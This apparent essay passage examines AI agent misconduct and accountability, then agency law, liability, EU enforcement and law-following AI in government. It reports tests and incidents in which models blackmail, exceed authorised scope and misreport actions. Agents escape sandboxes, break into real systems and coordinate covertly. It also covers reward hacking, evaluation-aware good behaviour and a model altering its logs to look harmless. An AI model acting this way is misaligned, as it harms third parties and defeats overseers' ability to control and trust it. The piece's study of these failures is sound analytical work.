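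How widely a model's good behaviour generalises beyond its training is uncertain. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone in the test, but misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A model may do well on a familiar test whether or not its good behaviour generalises, so developers have to test it in situations unlike its training.

### A shelved model and real break-ins

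Results can also get worse from one version to the next, though they improved in one of OpenAI's tests. The test gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while the later GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described as its most aligned model when it released it in early September 2026, never did.

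Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These weaknesses are worse together, because a principal who could have corrected an unauthorised action may never hear of it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approves of the decision but objects to a private company making it.

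OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July incident in which agents got out of test environments that the company had meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI was using these environments to measure how well its models could exploit security weaknesses. The agents broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended many of the agents to work separately, but they left one another messages, shared discoveries and divided up the work.

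A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of this. It ran without many of the safeguards that protect the public versions. OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent using the improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of this.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, in three separate incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. These models did not have to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that supplied it had left the internet connection open. Anthropic's prompt had told the models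 that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

Each incident involved a different model. In all four runs of the first, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was a real company, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. It published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour in newer models but warns that three incidents are too few to establish one.

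### What might cause the difference

Task length may explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it. Gupta and colleagues gave their models no memory or planning routine, and refusals still failed to carry over. OpenAI found that the agents behind the July break-ins had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and that some agents' strategies became riskier as they reasoned more. However, agents also tend to work longest on tasks they cannot solve, so these records do not separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

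We have better evidence about the effect of pressure to reach a goal. In Anthropic's simulated workplaces, models acted harmfully when they had no ethical way to reach their goals. OpenAI's test included 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. Two of Anthropic's three incidents likewise began when a model could not reach its fictional target and looked elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's result on impossible tasks indicates that this pressure doesn't always lead to misconduct.

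Unclear permission is a good explanation for Anthropic's incidents. The prompt didn't limit where the models could look, and Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment gives firmer evidence because they changed only the instructions. Safety reminders raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%.

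But clearer instructions would not have prevented everything. One of OpenAI's agents described the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another paused over whether the attack was authorised until a different agent posted "GO". It treated that message as authorisation, although the agent that posted it had no authority to give. In a benefits case, this would be like an agent accepting a message from the landlord's agent as the tenant's consent. Other agents on the board refused to take part, so the same model could respond to the same situation in different ways.

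The last possible explanation is training that rewards a model for completing tasks. A model that takes a shortcut to a high score, such as looking up the answer, may receive the same reward as one that did the work, and training then makes the shortcut more likely, a problem researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It concludes that this may have made the later break-ins more likely, which is a reasonable inference rather than an experimental result. The company now also rewards models for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task is impossible.

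Kutasov and colleagues reached a different conclusion about blackmail. In their experiments, misbehaviour declined as reward-based training continued, so they attribute blackmail to gaps in the safety training rather than to bad rewards. Each explanation may be right for a different behaviour. Cheating on a task can raise a model's score directly, but training never rewarded blackmailing a fictional engineer in a safety test. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their method would prevent reward hacking.

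### Contrived tests and real incidents

Many of these tests are contrived, and some evidence suggests that this affects the results. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude models treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The 96% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail its employer.

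A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, so it may have behaved well in order to pass. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Artificial tests can therefore overstate or understate how often a model misbehaves, and a very low rate deserves as much suspicion as a very high one.

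During the July incidents, Mythos 5 took its situation for a simulation, but its software ran on other people's computers. The incidents weaken a common reply to such tests, that a model misbehaves only because it takes the situation for fiction. An agent that can't reliably tell a test from ordinary work may treat ordinary work like a test.

However, the incidents provide little information about everyday agents, because the companies had asked these models to attack computer systems and had removed safeguards to see what they could do. Anthropic found no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own, and regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure, and the rate was more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. The law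 firm Lowenstein Sandler reasonably concludes that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

The small number of known cases does not show that such cases are rare. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500 of those it searched, but many of the others may have had no open internet connection, so that fraction is not the chance that a model with internet access breaks into a system. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found none of them until it searched in July, and the affected organisations had not noticed anything.

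## Whether an AI agent is an actor, and who answers for what it does

During tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, agents broke into other organisations' computers, which no employee had chosen as targets. One could say that the agents did it, or treat them as the companies' equipment and say that the companies did. The choice depends partly on what counts as an actor and partly on whom the law holds responsible.

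### What "actor" can mean

On the least demanding account, a system is an agent if its effects serve a goal. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, describes seven capacities that a system may have to different degrees. These are representing its surroundings, having goals, estimating how well each available behaviour would serve them, choosing between behaviours, planning, learning from the results, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva has only a few of these capacities. It swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle, but it cannot plan. Chai and Railton still count it as a simple agent, unlike a grain of sand carried by the same current.

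The philosopher Luciano Floridi similarly describes AI as agency without intelligence. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) explains that the criteria he developed with J. W. Sanders concern behaviour rather than minds. To count as an agent, a system must act on its environment and be acted on by it, be able to change its state without an immediate outside cause, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes. It is debatable whether a language-model agent meets the last criterion when it saves notes for later runs.

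A more demanding account requires beliefs and desires. The tenant appeals because she wants her money and believes that an appeal will get it. For Donald Davidson, this desire and belief both explain her action and cause it. In Christian List's version, which does not mention a brain, an agent needs states that encode how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both.

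List and Philip Pettit argue on this basis that well-organised groups, such as companies and courts, are agents in their own right, because we cannot otherwise make sense of what they do. Manuel Velasquez objects that only a company's members have intentions, and that we speak of the company's intentions "as if" it had a mind.

Harry Frankfurt set a higher standard in 1971, though for being a person rather than an agent. A person can assess her own desires and want some of them to prevail. A smoker who wants her desire to quit to prevail over her craving meets the standard even if she lights another cigarette. Enactivist philosophers instead tie agency to the way living things maintain themselves. Two of them, Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, concluded in 2025 that language models are not agents.

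The table applies these accounts to a dog, a company and a language-model agent. Several of the verdicts are open to argument.

| Account | Dog | Company | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects directed at a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs and desires | Yes, on most views | Yes for List and Pettit; only "as if" for Velasquez | Disputed: its context holds a goal and a record of facts, which may or may not count |
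| Assessing its own desires | Probably not | Arguably, when a board reviews the company's aims | Unproven: it can write such an assessment, but the text may not govern what it does |
| Living self-maintenance | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Creating legal rights and duties by its own acts | No | Yes | No |

The last row comes from a distinction Fourie considers neglected. Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties, and legal agency is the capacity to create them through one's own acts. A newborn is a legal person but cannot sign a contract. Fourie classifies agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A company's legal agency is conventional, while its moral agency is contested. For an individual AI system, both legal and moral agency are "controversial", and Fourie thinks it unlikely that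 any AI system has moral agency.

Different arguments about agents and democracy require different accounts of agency. If agents flood a public consultation with comments, staff have to deal with the comments whether or not the agents believe anything, so the least demanding account is enough. A claim that an agent would refuse an order because it is illegal requires something closer to beliefs and desires, since the agent's representation of the law has to affect what it does. Only claims that an agent itself deserves blame, or a political say of its own, require an account as demanding as Frankfurt's.

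### What the law means by an agent

Lawyers use "agent" in a different sense, for someone who acts on another person's behalf, such as a letting agent who signs a lease for a landlord. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) examines how far agency law fits AI, relying mainly on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law. An agency relationship arises when a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control.

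Suppose the tenant hires a human adviser to sort out her housing benefit. With her password he could do anything in her account, but he has authority only for what she asked and what is reasonably necessary to achieve it. Where her instructions are vague, he has to interpret them as she would reasonably want, and sometimes he has to ask. Kolt gives the example of telling an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment, without saying what to sell, to whom or how. One proposal is to train agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often.

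The adviser also has a duty of *disclosure*, which requires him to make a reasonable effort to tell the tenant anything he knows, or should know, that she would want to hear. This duty is hard to apply to software because researchers cannot reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports that accurately.

The duty of *loyalty* forbids him to profit personally from the transaction, help the other side, compete with her or use her confidential information for his own purposes. An AI agent may have no interests of its own, but the company that built it does, and could use the tenant's data for marketing. Kolt therefore considers a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to explain how its actions serve the user. But loyalty to the user would not have helped the stranger on the gym's waiting list. Kolt argues that agents should also consider people other than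 their users, but leaves open how to weigh those people's interests.

Finally, the adviser may appoint a *subagent* only if he reasonably believes that the tenant consents, or in an emergency when he cannot reach her. AI agents routinely start subagents, so the tenant would have to consent in advance to helpers she knows nothing about. It is also unsettled whether a subagent should report problems to her or only to the agent that started it.

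Agency law also covers the third parties an agent deals with. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), the rules for them depend largely on what they know about the relationship between principal and agent. A council that receives a form from software posing as an ordinary browser doesn't know the relationship exists.

### Where the comparison with a human agent fails

Under the *Restatement*, only a person, an organisation, a government or another entity with legal capacity can be an agent. Software has no such capacity, so the tenant's AI agent is not her agent in law, however closely its work resembles the adviser's. Raji and Bashir describe a proposal for "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse illegal instructions even from their principals. Its proponents regard these systems as "legal actors", which can have duties, but not as "legal persons". The distinction helps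 to tell developers what to build, but someone else would still have to pay when a system failed in its duty.

Software owns nothing with which to pay damages, and fines or prison do not deter something that values neither money nor freedom. Developers could try to make agents value these things, but Matthew Oliver, a scholar quoted by Kolt, points out that a program made to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Similarly, an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. In many cases penalties also address the wrong problem, because AI agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than the disloyalty that is common when human agents cause harm.

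The loss of deterrence may matter less than it seems. We punish people partly because we cannot directly change their dispositions, whereas a developer can retrain a model or remove one of its tools. But neither step compensates a person who has already lost money.

An AI agent also differs from a human adviser in that many copies of it can run at once. If the tenant's adviser is bad, she can dismiss him, and a regulator can protect his other clients by taking away his licence. Her AI agent is one run of a model that may be working for millions of people. If she revokes its access to her accounts, she protects only herself, and every other copy may have the same fault. A correction to the model can reach all the copies, but only the developer can make it.

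Chai and Railton think that law could still hold AI agents accountable, much as it does companies. A company has no unified mind, yet a court can fine it, declare it bankrupt or break it up. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that accountability requires consciousness. It is less helpful on penalties, because a fine works when a company has assets to lose and people who lose money with it, and an AI agent has neither. If the developer had to supply the assets, it would usually be simpler to fine the developer directly.

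Fourie proposes giving some AI systems legal agency without reducing the responsibility of their developers and owners, and compares this to employees, who remain separate legal agents while they work for a company. But the agent's liability could still end up replacing that of its developer. A developer could give each agent a small fund and argue that victims should seek compensation only from that fund, much as some businesses put risky activities into companies with few assets.

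### The responsibility gap

If the agent cannot answer for a harm, it may seem that nobody can. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004, in connection with machines that learn. Applied to agents, the argument has four premises:

1. A person answers for a harm only if she chose the act that caused it or could have foreseen it.
2. The user set a goal and did not choose the act.
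3. The developer built a general system and did not foresee the act.
4. The system cannot be blamed, since it is not a moral agent.

It follows that nobody answers for what the agent does. The gym case seems to fit this conclusion. Andrew asked for a better place on the waiting list, and probably nobody at the model's developer had imagined that request. The software could not compensate the stranger who lost a place.

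The fourth premise is plausible on most of the accounts above. The third is ambiguous. Perhaps nobody foresaw that this agent would delete this person's booking, but a developer could easily have foreseen that an agent able to change records would sometimes change the wrong one. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. Each published incident also makes it harder for companies to claim that they had no warning.

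People also answer for what they fail to do, so the first premise is false as a general rule. An employer who puts an untrained driver in a lorry can be responsible for a crash they did not choose. Similarly, an agent's deployer, the person or business that puts it into use, may have a duty to pick a suitable agent, limit its permissions and check its riskier actions. On this view, greater autonomy calls for more care from the deployer.

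Agency law could lead to the opposite result if courts applied it mechanically. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control she had, so a more autonomous agent would make her less liable. Oliver warns, in a passage that Kolt quotes, that this would give operators a perverse incentive to reduce their liability by supervising less.

The duty of care has limits too. Courts have to decide how much care was reasonable, with little settled practice for comparison. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) expected disputes over how industry standards should affect findings of negligence. Responsibility is spread among the developer of the model, the maker of the scaffold, the business that offers the product and the user, and each can blame another. A victim who has to prove negligence receives no compensation if all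 of them took reasonable care.

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. Many legal systems apply it to defective products and some dangerous animals, and legislators could extend it to harm by AI agents. If one filing in a thousand caused a loss of £500, strict liability would add 50p to the average cost of a filing. A company handling a million filings could easily include that in its price, and it would save money by preventing errors that cost less than £500 each to avoid. The tenant could not pass on the loss or prevent the error, which is a reason to make the company liable. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* suggests that regulators could also require minimum insurance, and points out that car insurers once pushed for airbags.

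The European Union is moving partly in this direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove negligence. But they must still show a defect, and the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not purely financial loss. It would probably not cover a missed benefit payment.

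Together, the two replies show that legislators can make someone answerable for almost any harm an agent causes. Part of the worry remains, because under strict liability a victim can receive compensation without anyone having to explain or justify what happened. That may be acceptable for a lost gym class, but people expect a public authority to give reasons as well as money.

### Whom people blame

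Judges and juries often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments, with participants from Britain and the United States, on how people make such judgements about AI. Each participant read a story in which someone's money disappears because an AI system, or in one experiment a person, hacks bank accounts. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party.

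In the first experiment, a user asked an AI system to make money, and the system chose to hack. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causation rating of 80 and the user 42. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the system decided for itself.

| What happens in the story | Causation: user | Causation: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
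| The user asks for money; the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek power and money, and hacks | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Carro and Lagnado attribute the shift between the first two rows to the AI's autonomy, but the change in the user's guilt could also explain it, since he orders a crime in the first story and makes an innocent request in the second. Autonomy may also have a limited effect, because letting the system choose its own goal, as in the third row, hardly changed the ratings. Participants still gave the user 48 for causation in that story, although he had chosen neither the goal nor the means.

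The third experiment swapped the roles. When an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack, participants rated the person above 90 for causation and the AI below 30. An AI that made the same choice had scored 80, so participants considered a person more responsible than a machine for it. When one party explicitly ordered the other to hack, participants held the human more responsible, whether that person gave the order or carried it out.

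Adding other parties to the story mostly lowered the user's ratings. In the fourth experiment, the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI, and the user's ratings fell while the AI's barely changed. In the fifth, the researchers divided the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted. The tool scored higher for causation than the model (78 against 69). The user scored 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI system, although he had done the same thing in both versions. In a real case, a jury's view of the user might therefore depend on how much technical detail the lawyers gave.

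The participants were judging a fictional crime with undisputed facts, not deciding who should pay. The results still weaken the idea of a responsibility gap as a description of ordinary opinion, since people blamed someone in every story. But when the AI chose the means, they tended to blame it more than the user, even though the AI is the only party that cannot compensate anyone.

### What the EU AI Act requires

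The European Union's AI Act places its duties on people and organisations, mainly the companies that develop or deploy AI. It has no separate rules for agents, but its rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them cover agents. Kolt notes that the Act requires human oversight in certain settings, monitoring of some systems after their release, and various records and disclosures. Many of these requirements concern "high-risk" uses and do not apply yet. Foo adds in a July 2026 Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that certain systems must tell users that they are dealing with AI.

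Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models. Fortune (2026) reported just before that date that the office was gaining 38 staff, that companies would have to document certain information, and that the Commission could interview their employees during an investigation. The office also has a channel for whistleblowers.

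The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic were an early case. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including whether the incidents affected any organisation based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

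The Act exempts research, and both sets of incidents occurred during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested avoiding the exemption by treating them as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That seems reasonable in substance, since an exemption for laboratory work makes most sense while the work stays in the laboratory, but the courts may have to decide whether the Act's wording supports it.

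Fourie writes that nobody has attributed the agents' unauthorised actions to the companies or to the developers who set up the tests. The Commission's inquiries suggest that this is changing, at least for the companies. But a fine would not compensate the organisations whose systems the agents entered, which would have to claim damages separately.

### Identifiers, logs and certificates

A claim or an investigation can succeed only if someone can establish which agent acted, for whom and on what instructions. Kolt discusses proposals for *agent identifiers*, which would show that an AI agent was involved in an activity, for *logs* of what it did, and for real-time monitoring. Outside auditors could also get access to the underlying models. If the tenant's agent misstated her rent in the appeal, the council would know from an identifier that software had filed it, and could use a log to find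 out whether the agent had misread the tenancy agreement or she had uploaded the wrong one.

Software has an advantage over a human adviser here because it can record every tool call automatically. The model's written reasoning is less dependable evidence, since it may not reflect how the system arrived at an action. The scaffold or the receiving institution should keep the log so that the agent cannot edit it. Fourie cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that Claude Mythos 5, when challenged during a security test, altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

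Complete logs would also create a privacy problem, as Toner and colleagues recognised in 2024. A record that explains the tenant's appeal would contain her emails, bank details and perhaps her neighbours' names. Exposure would be limited if her provider kept the full log and the council received only the identifier, though a court would need the power to order disclosure of the rest.

Autonomy certificates, which would limit how independently an agent may operate, could help establish fault. The developer would have to submit evidence that the agent stays within that limit, and the certificate would accompany the agent so other developers and agents could read it. If a business let an agent file appeals alone when the agent's certificate required a person's approval, a court would have a clear reason to find the business careless. A business that stayed within the certificate could still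 be at fault, for example if it ignored complaints that the agent kept misreading tenancy agreements.

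## Agents inside the state: obedience, reasons and public power

So far, the tenant's agent has dealt with a council staffed by people. The council could also run its own agents, as could a tax office, a prison service or an army. These agents' mistakes would carry the authority of the state, and the people affected usually couldn't go elsewhere.

### Hazards without a forecast

In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar give one of the fullest accounts of what agents might do to democracy. They assume that companies will soon build agents that do a wide range of computer work as well as competent or expert people. They also draw the distinction between task autonomy and role autonomy. These agents would have a lot of the first but, like current agents, little of the second.

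Lazar and Cuéllar call their method anticipatory ethics. It identifies features of a technology that are likely to help or harm people in the conditions where they will use it, but it does not combine these effects into a forecast. There is good reason to avoid forecasting. When generative AI was new, many writers predicted that fake content would bring down democracies, but Lazar and Cuéllar think it has hardly mattered so far because democracies had more serious problems. The drawback is that the method can identify a hazard without establishing whether it is likely enough to justify giving up the technology's benefits.

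Lazar and Cuéllar assess harm to democracy by looking at democratic values. They ask whether citizens take part in public decisions, directly or through representatives, and whether citizens have the freedoms that self-government requires. They also reject the common approach of looking only at formal institutions, which counts a country as a democracy as long as it holds competitive elections and the losers hand over power. On that view, agents damage democracy only if they help to end competitive elections or the transfer of power.

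Suppose a welfare ministry replaces its caseworkers with agents, and claimants can no longer find out why they have lost their benefits. This would count as a loss under the measure based on values, but not under the institutional measure, because elections continue as before. The measure based on values covers more but is harder to apply, because people disagree about how much participation is enough, and a critic can describe almost any unwelcome policy as a loss of self-rule. Unusually, the argument about obedient agents would matter under either measure.

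### The obedience argument

Leaders need other people to carry out their orders. Lazar and Cuéllar warn that an administration run by perfectly obedient agents would let them wear the state "like an exoskeleton". The argument has four premises:

1. A leader's orders take effect only if officials, police and soldiers carry them out.
2. Some of these people refuse, delay or expose unlawful orders.
3. AI agents carry out instructions by default.
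4. Governments can replace many of these people with agents.

It follows that replacing them would remove a check on the leader.

The first premise is the most secure. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, recalls President Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen. Nearly three million people work for the US executive branch, and Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked there, argues that this has limited presidents more than constitutional law has. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) similarly describes the number and continuity of public servants as "ballast".

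Officials may resist an unlawful order because they think it wrong or because they fear prosecution under a later president. They can also tell the public about it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that Americans learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison because people inside the government spoke up.

But human officials often comply. In the Netherlands, a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, according to Taipei Times (2026). It treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk. Parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros that they did not owe, and the authorities took more than 2,000 children into care. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts. Neither system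 was an agent in the sense used here, and both operated in agencies with human staff. The cases suggest that staff are a weak check on harm that reaches them as routine work, though they may be a better check on a plainly extraordinary order, such as one to arrest the leader of the opposition.

The third premise is broadly right about what developers aim for. An agent has no career or liberty to lose, and the Institute for Law & AI expects governments to get agents optimised for obedience and designed to keep secrets, unless the law requires otherwise. Current models do refuse some requests, but once they have tools they often comply with requests they would refuse in chat. Agents also exceed their instructions, as the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. Neither refusing requests nor exceeding instructions makes an agent a substitute for an official with scruples, because an agent may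 disobey for reasons unrelated to whether the order was lawful.

In *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) measured how strongly the internal activity of three models matched patterns associated with honesty and with civic ideas, such as a person's role in an institution. In one model, honesty scored 0.707 and civic role –0.047, which they interpret as a tendency to treat people as separate individuals rather than as holders of an office. The models were small and old, and the scenarios had no particular framing. An agent whose prompt describes its duties as a tax inspector might do better.

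Nobody has come close to the large-scale replacement in the fourth premise. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites an American official who told the *Washington Post* that the goal of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then led by Elon Musk, was "replacing the human workforce with machines." By September 2025, *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, 2025) found little cost saving and few successful examples of automation.

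The argument holds even if agents replace only some officials. Suppose an unlawful order requires the co-operation of 50 officials, each has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop or expose the order. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If agents take over most of the work and only five officials remain, that chance rises to about 77%. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real officials influence one another and one refusal is often not enough. A leader could also choose the remaining five for their loyalty, which would make refusal even less likely. Agents that sometimes refuse would not restore the original odds, because copies of one model tend to respond in similar ways and so provide far fewer independent chances of refusal than their number suggests.

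A government could also weaken this check while keeping its staff. In January 2025, the Trump administration sent federal employees an email that asked them to return to the office and pledge loyalty, or to resign on deferred terms. Rozenshtein reports that DOGE used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to review and classify the replies. DOGE later asked employees to list what they had done each week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein argues that the same technology could search every work email for signs of dissent, and that Meta could not prevent this because anyone can download and run the model. A model that only reads and classifies text would be enough to identify officials who might resist, so a government would not need an agent for this.

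### When officials resist an elected government

Resistance by unelected staff can itself be undemocratic. Voters choose a government partly for its programme, and an official who quietly delays a lawful policy because she dislikes it defeats their choice.

Rozenshtein considers how far this reply might be taken. The US Supreme Court has supported presidential control of the executive branch by emphasising that only the president and vice-president are elected by the entire nation. A developer could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies could then use it to check every memo and recommendation against that president's predicted wishes. On the Court's reasoning, this would seem to make government more democratic, which Rozenshtein presents as the absurd result of a bad argument.

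He is right to reject it. Such a model would generate presidential "opinions" on matters the president had never thought about, such as wetland permits or organic labels, and it is hard to see how voters could have endorsed those. Voters also elect the legislature, whose laws the executive is supposed to carry out.

Still, the reply exposes a weakness in the obedience argument, which can make all resistance sound valuable. An official who refuses an unlawful order upholds what elected legislators have decided, while one who obstructs a lawful order replaces their judgement with her own. An agent could in principle refuse unlawful orders and carry out lawful ones promptly, which would make it better in that respect than many human civil servants.

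Using agents would still remove delays that give courts time to act. The Institute for Law & AI warns that agents working quickly across many government bodies could finish before a judge can intervene. People would have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is difficult against the federal government. Schneier on Security adds that a new leader could change how the whole government behaves almost at once, which would make every transfer of power more consequential.

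Lazar and Cuéllar accept that a more effective bureaucracy could help citizens govern themselves, and that agents might detect officials who favour their friends. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) defends using AI as part of a bureaucracy's structure, provided that responsibility stays with human officials who answer to elected ones. This condition is sensible, but a bureaucracy can easily meet it on paper by placing a person above every agent in the organisation chart, even if that person makes hardly any decisions.

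### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building the missing check into the agents. In high-stakes settings such as government, the law would require law-following AIs, which would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that is loyal to its principal without this limit an "AI henchman". Such an agent has a reason to obey the law only when its principal would lose more from being caught than gain from the crime.

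They illustrate the danger with an invented prison case. A prisoner needs a daily medicine to protect his eyesight. After he disrespects a guard, the warden makes an example of him by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. Under American law he can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages, even if the state itself is immune from suit. If an AI agent ran the prison and forged the same note, there would be no warden to sue. The medical staff would not be liable because the agent had deceived them, and the state would still be immune.

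A legislature could close this gap by allowing people to sue the state, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a similar right to sue the federal government. Because money would not restore the prisoner's sight, they also want to keep such agents out of powerful posts. They compare this to the rules that bar people with certain convictions from the FBI and the armed forces.

Current models can read and discuss statutes well, so legal knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. It is harder to ensure that an agent acts on that knowledge. Instructions to behave safely have reduced forbidden tool calls but not eliminated them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before governments entrust an agent with power, they must verify that it will obey the law even when told not to. Verifying this would require testing the agent with working tools.

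*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars. Few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials. They were less sure how agents designed to follow the law would work, including how they should interpret it. An agent could follow a statute's wording or its purpose, or it could predict what a court would decide. It could also be too strict. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and an agent that refused every technical breach might stop an office from working.

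Existing law may also be the wrong standard for some of what agents do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on a person's intent, which is hard to establish for software. It adds that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a citizen has the right to request public records, but a million requests in an hour could shut down the office that answers them.

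The most difficult objection is that a built-in power of refusal gives political influence to whoever trains the model. A company that nobody voted for can block the acts of an elected government if it determines which orders its model treats as unlawful.

O'Keefe and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, so they want refusals to depend on the law rather than on a developer's moral values. They cite the early 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 after Google tried to make its images more varied. They argue that laws have a better claim than moral values to bind everyone, because elected legislatures pass laws and courts can settle disputes about what they mean, while ethics has no such procedure.

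This is a good answer for clear cases like the forged medical note, but less helpful when lawyers disagree about an order, as they often do in a constitutional crisis, because someone's interpretation has to prevail. If the agent defers to the government's own lawyers, a leader can ask them for a favourable opinion. The Institute for Law & AI reports that US administrations increasingly use opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel this way. If the agent defers to its developer's interpretation, the company regains its veto.

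A better arrangement might be for the agent to pause a disputed order, refer it to a named official and obey any court ruling. This would restore a human check on the few orders that most need one, though it would cause some delay. The arrangement would also depend on the government's willingness to use a restricted model. The Institute for Law & AI lists attempts by the US government to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against government misuse. A government that failed to persuade a company could also modify an openly available model itself.

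### Reasons, and someone to give them

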